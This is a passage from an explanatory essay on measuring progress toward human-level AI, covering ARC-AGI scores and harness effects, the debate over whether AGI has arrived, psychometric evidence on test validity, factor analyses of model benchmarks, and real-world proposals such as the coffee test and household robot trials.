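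ARC Prize has tested more people with each version of ARC-AGI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each task, and ARC Prize required at least two of them to solve it. For ARC-AGI-3, it tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that they were paid $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed.

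ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, which means that some people solved each one, not that a typical adult solves them all. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, which excludes everyone who gave up or got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low figure, but even a much higher one would put the average person well below 100%.

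AI scores have risen on all three versions of ARC-AGI. In the 2024 contest, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, under tight limits on computing. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

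Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. The best score at the test's release was 0.50%, after ARC Prize rescored it in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for those two newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then set a record of 7.8%, which stood until Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. How much warning such a fast rise gives depends on when the same abilities appear outside the test.

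Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The Standard harness lets any company's model carry forward little beyond the notes it chooses to keep, so it is the right one for comparing models. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared this 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, when the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%.

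Even on one harness, Astra's score depends on how much reasoning it does before acting. ARC Prize ran it at six reasoning settings. It scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 35.2% with no reasoning, which was twice its 17.5% at the second-lowest setting. The highest setting was also the cheapest, at about $26,000 for the whole test, compared with about $48,000 for the medium setting. People's scores aren't broken down this way, so comparing GPT-6 Astra with people requires specifying the setting. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for people is about right, Astra scored above the average tester at its three highest settings and below at the other three.

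ARC Prize's *Results* page lists higher scores since then. Some of the models on it make an odd comparison:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
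| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the ARC-AGI-3 figures may come from either harness, so they can't simply be added to the series that ends at 62.7%. But at face value, they show three companies at or near the top of a test on which no model had reached 1% in the spring.

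Inkling 2 Small is 2 points behind Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-1 and about 10 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, but about 95 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. A difference in harness might explain some of the ARC-AGI-3 gap, but most of it probably comes from the test itself, since a player who can't work out the goal of a game makes almost no progress. A tester with only the first two versions would have called these models nearly equal. All three versions come from the same designers and are supposed to measure progress towards the same thing, so it is worrying that a high score on the first two is such a poor predictor of performance on the third.

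ARC Prize was also wrong to expect that even a machine able to finish the games would need many more actions than people because it would have to explore more. On the harness where Astra scored 99.9%, it used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

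### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI has already reached AGI, citing olympiad medals and similar achievements. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that much of the case rests on benchmark scores and that Chen's group counts success on the Turing test as evidence of AGI.

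The critics complain that such claims change what AGI means. They say the term originally stood for flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people have only recently redefined it as good benchmark scores or the ability to do most paid work. But Burnell and colleagues quote the first known use of the term, by Mark Gubrud in 1997, which is quite close to the paid-work standard. It required systems to be usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Chen's group can fairly reply that the meaning was never fixed, though they then have to say which meaning they are using.

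A more serious complaint is that benchmarks are easy to game. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that was reported to have passed the Turing test but had exploited superficial cues and gullible judges. They also cite medical studies in which models answered accurately even without key information, but their answers became unstable when the questions changed slightly. This is Jilk's worry about test protocol engineering, and it applies most to public tests. It applies less to ARC-AGI-3, whose hidden games require a player to learn rules it has never seen. But a company can still train a model on similar games, and skill at unfamiliar games may not carry over to unfamiliar jobs.

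The critics go further and argue that benchmark scores, even across many tasks, can't be sufficient evidence of general intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-authored and which treats a score of 100% as AGI. The difference may be that its battery covers the foundations of cognition and lets graders keep changing the questions. If so, the disagreement is about which tests to use, and a good enough battery could settle it.

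The critics' economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and analyses from 2023 which found that AI could reliably do only a small part of most jobs. The 2023 analyses predate every model in the table above. Businesses also take years to adopt a new technology, so a very capable machine could still have a small economic effect. Using this evidence is also inconsistent with the critics' objection, made just before, to judging AGI in economic terms.

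They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Researchers once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the birds could reason about people in general. In a more recent experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still answered confidently.

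That result is a good reason to distrust agreement on the final answers, but behavioural tests are still worthwhile, because the models' misplaced confidence is itself behaviour that the experimenters measured. A test that scored people and machines on how well their confidence matched the evidence would have revealed the difference. In DeepMind's framework, such a test would fall under metacognition, one of the four faculties for which Burnell and colleagues say good tests are scarce.

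The argument resumed when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling it the best model the foundation had tested and "a meaningful step change". ARC Prize said, however, that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and TNW quotes its co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

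When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra beat the human baseline on it, the foundation said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover only a small part of that. Each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, unlike when dealing with customers in a café.

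The batteries therefore lead to different answers to the question Chen's group raised. By the Hendrycks definition, GPT-5 was well short of AGI in October 2025, and its largest gap was in remembering new things. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models of November 2026 have no measurable gap left. DeepMind's framework could provide the fullest comparison with a typical adult, ability by ability, but it first needs the missing tests and the human sample. If someone publishes a full profile of a current model, the memory and learning scores will matter most, because winning every game in ARC-AGI-3 does not require a model to remember any of them the following week.

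## Why should a score say anything about abilities the test leaves out?

Every test leaves out most of what people can do. Treating a high score as a sign of human-level cognition means assuming that the system would also do well at things the test didn't include. Employers make a similar assumption when they give job applicants a written test, and psychologists have been checking it for more than a century.

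### What a test score tells an employer

In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists usually call what the tests have in common general mental ability, or g. It is linked to practical tests too. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, give a correlation of 0.48 between general ability and tests of job knowledge, and 0.38 between general ability and samples of the work itself. (A correlation of 0 means that one score is no help in predicting the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.)

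General ability also predicts how well people do their jobs. The classic estimate of the correlation is Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, which comes from a US Department of Labor analysis of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The same data gave 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled ones. Most research of this kind uses supervisors' ratings to measure job performance.

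Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that correlations between selection measures and job performance were considerably lower than psychologists had thought. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), lists three estimates for general ability: the old 0.51, their own 0.31 and a newer 0.23.

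The estimate fell mainly because earlier analyses had applied a statistical correction that was usually too large. If an employer hires only high scorers, the staff all have similar scores, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all the applicants, so researchers scale it up. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had hardly ever chosen those people by the test in question, so there was usually little to correct. Some psychologists think the new figure is too low, partly because it doesn't take the complexity of the job into account.

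None of the three estimates makes a test score a very good guide to an individual. If scores and performance both follow the usual bell curve, they mean the following:

| Correlation | Share of the variation in performance that scores account for | Chance that the higher scorer of two applicants is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.23 | 5% | 57% |

A 57% chance of picking the better worker is seven percentage points better than a coin toss. That can still be useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, but it is a weak basis for saying what any one of them can do.

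Employers get by with such weak predictions because they can assume a lot about applicants. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that hiring methods look for differences between applicants and assume that all of them can perceive, reason and communicate well enough to work. For example, employers don't test whether a prospective café manager would notice that the kitchen has no stove. They can interpret a person's test score using what they already know about adult humans, but they can't do this with a machine's score.

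### There is no average machine

In 2011, after IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to give their machines IQ tests instead. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that Sanghi and Dowe's small 2003 program had already done quite well on them. The program had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and it took a third-year undergraduate a quarter of a semester to write.

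The program could handle only two kinds of question. One asks for the missing number or letter in a series, such as 65 after 3, 5, 9, 17, 33. The other asks for letters that complete two or more words. For every other kind, the experimenters gave it the score expected from random guessing. It still beat the human average of 100 on some tests. A person with that score could almost certainly hold a conversation and find the way home, but the program could only answer those two kinds of question.

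Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that a correlation is always a property of a population. Psychologists know that skill at solving number series correlates with other abilities because they have tested many people on both. There is no comparable population of machines, and the idea of an "average" machine makes no sense to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, because a programmer can build almost any combination of strengths and weaknesses, including a program that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right.

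Giving machines only the tests most closely tied to general ability in people would not solve this problem. Completing number series is one of those tests, and the little program was good at it. Reading distorted letters, which websites used for years to keep programs out, probably has very little to do with general ability, yet machines of the time were bad at it.

They had also tried to define difficulty without relying on any population. Hernández-Orallo had earlier devised a test of letter series. He defined the difficulty of each series as, roughly, the number of instructions in the shortest program that could generate it. People's scores on the test correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the small program scored slightly higher than people did. A later project built an early version of a "universal" test, which gave people and simple learning programs exactly the same tasks through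 different interfaces. People did not clearly outperform the programs on that test either, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that the trial version didn't measure intelligence properly. A mathematical definition of difficulty is useful, but it can't show that a machine that solves the hard problems has any other ability.

### The ten components

A narrow program can therefore score too high. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, argued that a machine well on its way to general intelligence might also score too low. If so, scores could overstate some systems' progress and understate others', and there might be no good test of partial progress.

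Their argument starts from what they call cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. Suppose there are ten. A system with all ten would be at the human level, one with eight would be severely impaired, and one with six or seven could hardly do anything. They stress that nobody has a list of the components and that there may be many other routes to the same result.

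They then make a stronger assumption: for any given task, someone can build a system that is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task better than those six would. They think this is plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others needs more flexibility than one that works alone, so it is harder to build. Goertzel and Wigmore had found this in their own work on OpenCog, a system intended to become generally intelligent. They call the combined hypothesis "tricky cognitive synergy", where "tricky" means that small changes in how a system is built can make a high-level property appear or disappear.

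Suppose two teams enter the same story-comprehension test. One has built six of the ten components of a general system and scores 15%. The other has written a program that only answers questions about stories, and it scores 60%. A government watching the scores would worry about the second team. Two years later, the first team adds the last four components and its score jumps to 95%. The government would have had a false alarm about the narrow program and no warning of the general system.

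Several commenters on the original post suggested using many tests. Goertzel objected that the result would depend on how the tester weighted them. That is a fair point about totals, but a broad set of unseen tests would still catch most narrow programs, because a program that only answers questions about stories would fail the other tests. A broad set would not help the team with six components, whose system would score badly on every test. Adding tests can therefore reduce the false alarms but not the missed events.

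If the hypothesis is right, it also explains why correlations in people are a poor guide to machines. Nearly all adults have all ten components and differ only in how well each one works, whereas a machine can lack a component altogether. Among people, patients with brain injuries come closest to this. A reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment commented that tests could reliably show that a patient had trouble planning, but seldom which underlying process was damaged.

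Goertzel and Wigmore say they have proved nothing. They also had an interest in the conclusion, since it excuses the builders of a general system from producing impressive results along the way. They acknowledge that it could look like an excuse and say they would celebrate if someone found a good measure.

### Large models and the missing components

Language models are difficult to fit into this picture because they are incomplete, yet have improved on many tests together. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not built only for planning, beat the best specialised program on the planning puzzles. On the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage but got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. If storing memories is one of the ten components, a system can lack it and still be very good at many other things.

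The strong version of the hypothesis, in which a narrow system beats an incomplete general one at every task, seems wrong for at least some important tasks. A defender could say that language models were always just unusually broad narrow systems, not partly complete general intelligences. But then no evidence from today's AI could count against the hypothesis, and it would be little help in interpreting today's scores.

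A weaker version of the argument still holds. Some tasks need several abilities at once, and a system that lacks one of them may fail almost completely. ARC-AGI-3 may be an example. Its best scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% within a year, which is roughly the pattern that synergy between abilities would produce, although there were intermediate scores on the way.

Goertzel and Wigmore predicted that for any test that might measure partial progress, some researchers would think only an advanced general system could pass it and others would think a narrow method could. Their examples of such tests included learning to play an arbitrary video game from experience. This prediction was right, since machines can now win ARC Prize's unfamiliar games and researchers are still arguing about how much that proves.

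### One number for 179 models

The correlations that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought nobody could calculate in 2012 are now fairly easy to get, because developers have released hundreds of broadly similar models and testers have run them on the same benchmarks. Whether these models make up a population in the psychologist's sense is debatable, but they come much closer to one than anything that existed then.

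Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Ho and Denain work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets one number for capability. Each benchmark gets one for difficulty and one for slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability does. The formula is:

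score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The scale is set so that WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style sentences, has a difficulty of 0. Its slope is 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, the same models would score about 6% and 61%.

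The formula works better than one might expect. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation between models on average. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't really capture what AI models can do, but they chose one for simplicity. Some of the formula's errors may reflect developers' different priorities. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

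Ho and colleagues also tested whether their single capability score could predict a measure outside the 38 benchmarks. They used the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. A couple of benchmarks, including a well-known coding test, predicted worse than guessing the average. A score based on many tests therefore seems to predict performance on tasks that weren't among them. But METR's tasks are laboratory tests too, so this doesn't show that the score would predict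 success in a real job.

### Shoe sizes and release dates

Other researchers have found the same pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scores, or factors, that would explain why test results rise and fall together. According to *One Capability or Many?*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Researchers disagree about the number of factors. One group found three and another found eight, partly because they used different rules for when to stop adding factors.

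*One Capability or Many?* covers 421 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meant to reflect paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, so the main results depend on those. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. In a three-factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

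AI models get better at most things from year to year as developers use more computing power and data, so two unrelated abilities could rise together. This could explain at least some of the correlation between models' test scores, even if machines have no g of their own. Similarly, among children aged 3 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words because both foot size and vocabulary increase with age, but shoe size is a poor predictor of vocabulary among ten-year-olds.

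The study checked for this by removing the part of each score that release date could predict, which is a bit like comparing children of the same age. The largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 configurations, the margin of error is wide enough that the share may not have fallen at all. The adjustment also removes some real progress, since newer models are better partly because their developers learned how to improve them. So models of the same age probably have a general factor, but its size is uncertain.

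The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule the study had set in advance. On that evidence, they measure much the same thing as the academic ones. The study then hid each economic benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. With linear models, the improvement is small but larger than chance would explain. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the average did better than the three factors. The eleven always included the other three economic benchmarks, so hiding all four at once would be a harder test, and a more relevant one for whether academic scores predict performance at work.

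None of these analyses can account for an ability that every model lacks, because a correlation needs variation and there is none when every model scores zero. The general factor in machines therefore covers only abilities that some models have and others lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on long-term memory storage. Including it in a factor analysis of the two models would have added nothing, but the remaining abilities would have looked like a complete account without it.

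### Where the bar was

An average score also does not show which questions a system got wrong. Prunty and colleagues compare this with knowing that a high jumper cleared 85% of attempts. Knowing that the athlete can clear two metres is much more useful, because it allows us to predict a failure at three. To make similar predictions about an AI system, a tester has to know how difficult each question is.

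ADeLe, a method developed by Zhou and colleagues, rates how much of each mental ability a test question demands. Experts write a scoring guide for each ability, describing what a question at each level of demand looks like. A language model then applies the guides to thousands of existing benchmark questions. One question might need a lot of factual knowledge but hardly any planning. A tester can estimate a system's level on each ability from the questions it passes, then use those levels to predict its result on a new question that has been rated the same way. The tester still can't estimate an ability that no question demands, but can see from the ratings that it is missing.

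Prunty and colleagues, a team led from the University of Cambridge, used this method to profile six models from Google and OpenAI. They used two language models to rate how much 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks demanded of each of 18 abilities. The two sets of ratings didn't agree on two of the abilities, so the researchers dropped them. One was prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. They merged the other 16 into eight because hard questions tend to demand many abilities at once. No question reached the top level of demand on any of the eight, so the profiles can't show how a system would perform on the most demanding tasks.

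The method also needs a rule for predicting success when a system is strong in most of the abilities a question needs but weak in one. This is a numerical version of Goertzel and Wigmore's problem. Suppose a question needs three abilities, and the system is 3 units above the required level on two of them and 3 units below on the third. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the rule uses the average margin, +1, and the same kind of S-shaped curve gives a 73% chance of success. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the rule uses that ability's margin, −3, and the chance is about 5%. Prunty and colleagues chose a rule between these two, which gives about 13% in this example.

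They picked that rule as a compromise after checking how well several rules recovered the known abilities of 20 simulated systems. A rule closer to the weakest-ability one did slightly better on average, but the chosen rule did best when each was judged by the ability it recovered worst. They left the question of whether real tasks follow the chosen rule to future work. The choice matters because a tester can overlook a missing ability if strengths make up for weaknesses, but if the weakest ability decides everything, one missing ability makes all the other scores nearly useless for forecasting.

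All six models had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in reasoning about objects and actions. One of their weakest abilities was object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. If every language model has a similar profile, a tester who knows a few of a new model's scores can make a decent guess at the others. But six models from two companies are a small sample, and a system that isn't built in roughly the same way might not fit the pattern.

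### What 410 employees left out

To connect the profiles with work, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six broad types of job and kept 410 responses. Each person picked the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. The researchers weighted each model's abilities by these points to score its suitability for each of 18 activities.

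Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the employees gave most of their points to the same few abilities, such as planning, language and memory, for every activity. The scores also indicate only that one model is a better match than another for, say, administrative work, not how likely either is to do it properly. Prunty and colleagues didn't check the scores against results in actual jobs, which they say still needs to be done.

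Another weakness of the survey was that employees seldom chose object permanence, spatial reasoning or awareness of their own thinking. Prunty and colleagues suspect that this was because people use these abilities without noticing, and that the work may well depend on them. People are likely to forget abilities that everyone they work with has. But a machine may lack them, so a list of requirements written by human workers may omit the abilities most likely to cause trouble.

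### Who is ahead, and how far there is to go

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and the author of a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and that he has studied why they drove progress anyway. Benchmarks may have done so partly because rankings carry over from one test to another better than scores do. If a test is 10 points too easy for everybody, every score is too high, but the ranking is still correct.

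There is some evidence that a score reflects abilities the test leaves out. *One Capability or Many?* mentions a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination changed the index by a factor of about 1.6 a year but left the order of the models almost exactly the same. Similarly, in 14 of the 15 possible pairs among the six models compared earlier, the model that did better on ARC-AGI-2 also did better on ARC-AGI-3, although the scores may come from different harnesses. The size of the gaps between models did not carry over, as Inkling 2 Small's very low score on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

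A company choosing between two models may only need to know which ranks higher. A government that wants advance warning needs to know how far the best model is from the human level, which a ranking of models doesn't show. Adding people to the ranking probably wouldn't solve this, because rankings are likely to carry over to other tests only among similar systems. For example, Sanghi and Dowe's program ranked above the average person on some IQ tests but would have come last on nearly any other test.

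## Which real-world tasks have been proposed as proof, and how close are machines to passing them?

A test score is only indirect evidence that a machine could hold a job or help around the house, so several people have proposed testing machines on real-world tasks instead. These tasks range from making a cup of coffee to doing every job in the economy.

### Every job on the list

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested in 2005 replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his answer to colleagues who might find this far too difficult, in which he asked what else human-level AI could mean, since humans do all of those things.

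Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), list 22 sample jobs from a job bank of more than 1,500, including paralegal, geographer, marriage counsellor, dishwasher and roofer's helper. At least eight of the 22 are mainly manual, so a system that worked only through a screen could do at most 14 (64%). Some of those 14, such as security guard, probably need a body too.

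No single person does all of those jobs, so the standard is the whole workforce, which is far above the typical adult. A typical adult can learn any one of many jobs, and Nilsson wanted machines that people could teach in the same way, but his pass mark doesn't require this ability to learn. In principle, an engineer could pass with 1,500 specialised machines and a program that picks the right one. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, call this the "big switch statement" approach and see it as the obvious risk of any test that consists of a long list of tasks.

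### A stranger's kitchen

In a 2007 interview, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak questioned whether any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A participant in a 2009 workshop on routes to AGI turned his doubt into the coffee test, and Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* contains the first write-up. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the test as "often attributed" to Wozniak.

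The robot starts at the front door of a typical home. It has to ring or knock, explain itself, go in when invited, find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

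Adams and colleagues, from the same workshop, add details that make the task harder. The robot must notice if it has knocked on the wrong door or isn't welcome. It must follow a pointing finger and avoid the pets. If some of the equipment is missing, it must work out that a drip pot is usable without its top but a percolator isn't.

A screen test could present each of these problems separately. In the kitchen, the robot also has to notice that there is a problem, as Mona failed to do when the stove was missing.

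Adams and colleagues think that most 10-year-olds could pass this test in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice, so it requires less than a typical adult can do. They also think cheating would be extremely difficult, because programming the movements for every kind of coffee maker would cost too much, and the only economical solution would be a robot that could learn any similar chore.

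This economic argument is weaker now, because a company can record people making coffee in thousands of kitchens and train a robot on the recordings. That robot might pass in most homes and still be unable to make toast. A tester could keep a robot that only makes coffee from passing by choosing the chore at random just before it enters the home.

### A degree and a model Ferrari

Ben Goertzel, one of the workshop's organisers, suggested in 2012 that a robot would count as an AGI if it could enrol in a human university, take classes as other students do and get its degree. Unlike an exam, a degree takes years, so the robot would have to remember material from earlier terms. It would also have to find the right room and get on with its laboratory partners.

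But in many degrees, most marks come from written work. A robot could sit through the lectures without following them and have a language model do its assignments. In 2024, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, gave GPT-4 questions from 50 of their courses, and it answered about 66% of them correctly. Current models would almost certainly do better. That was a laboratory test of coursework, though, and no robot appears to have earned a degree by attending classes.

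Earlier versions of the idea didn't require a robot. Goertzel (2008), in *AGI Intelligence Testing*, proposed judging AI systems by how well they did in existing online courses. Adams and colleagues imagined an AI student on a big screen in a high-school classroom. They would survey the AI's classmates about it and measure whether its presence affected what the classmates learned, so a language model that only wrote good essays would have trouble with this part of the test.

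Metaculus, a forecasting website, joins written tests to a physical one in its question about when the first general AI system will arrive. A single system has to do four things:

- hold a two-hour conversation, with pictures and audio, without being exposed by people who are trying to unmask it
- average at least 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt
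- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions that people can read

The question excludes a bundle of separate specialised programs. For example, the system should be able to explain its exam answers or report its progress on the car. This protects against the big switch statement better than anything in Nilsson's test, though developers could still train the system on model kits.

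Assembling the model car looks like the hardest part. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) put assembling IKEA furniture at an "early research stage" in February 2026. In the closest demonstration they found, a robot at Berkeley positioned planks of a single type while a person drove all the screws. A model car has more parts than that, and they are smaller.

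### Thirty rented homes

No robot is documented to have passed the full coffee test, but robots have begun doing other chores in homes where they hadn't trained. In September 2026, the American company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they had to tidy the living room, fold towels or make a bed. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that they succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%.

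According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure set the rules for its household tests in advance and gave no partial credit. To tidy a living room, a robot had to put all of the 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy. The corners of a folded towel had to meet to within an inch. An attempt failed if a person stepped in for safety reasons. Without knowing which model they were grading, graders compared Helix 2.5 with an otherwise identical model that had not first trained on Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour. The model without that training succeeded 9% of the time.

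The robots had already learned these three chores in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new to them. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company had rented the homes, and 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that the testers set out the objects before each attempt. Figure therefore controlled the tasks, the starting positions and the scoring, but not the rooms or the furniture. It was a good laboratory test held in real homes, but a robot could pass it without having to deal with anyone who lived there.

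Figure also measured the results itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that they had not been independently peer reviewed. With 420 attempts, chance alone could move the result by about 5 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because each home accounts for about 14 attempts. The choice of chores probably matters more than either, because a company naturally picks chores that its robot has some hope of doing.

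The rise from 9% to 56% shows the value of the recordings, not progress over time, because Figure trained both models for the same experiment. A better measure of progress is the comparison with Figure's previous model, Helix 02, which needed data from the place where it would work. Figure says that Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, had the same success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single familiar site.

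Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large consumer market, even at around $20,000. Figure's robots are well short of that level of reliability. Apple reported a higher success rate in November. According to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026), Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and the robot then succeeded 91% of the time in unfamiliar real interiors. But companies test their robots under different rules, so a 91% success rate at one could easily be a worse performance than 56% at another.

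### Espresso on camera

Most of the other evidence comes from demonstrations, where the company chooses the room and which recording to publish. In January 2026, Figure showed Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). A demonstration like this proves that a robot can do something at least once, but it doesn't show how many attempts came before.

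In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes a wheeled robot called Memo, from Sunday Robotics, making an espresso in a Californian kitchen. It filled and tamped the filter, locked it into the machine, started the brew and delivered the cup. In another demonstration, researchers from Stanford and Caltech connected GPT-6 Astra to a small humanoid robot, in a system called HomeBody. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that the robot explored a kitchen it had never seen, gathered up bags of coffee, threw away spoiled milk and found someone's tablets in a drawer. The researchers have shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and they sped up parts of the video fourteenfold.

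Set against the stages of the coffee test, the evidence looks like this:

| Stage | Nearest result so far | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knock, explain itself, be let in | Language models can manage the conversation, but the home trials above did not include it | None for the whole stage |
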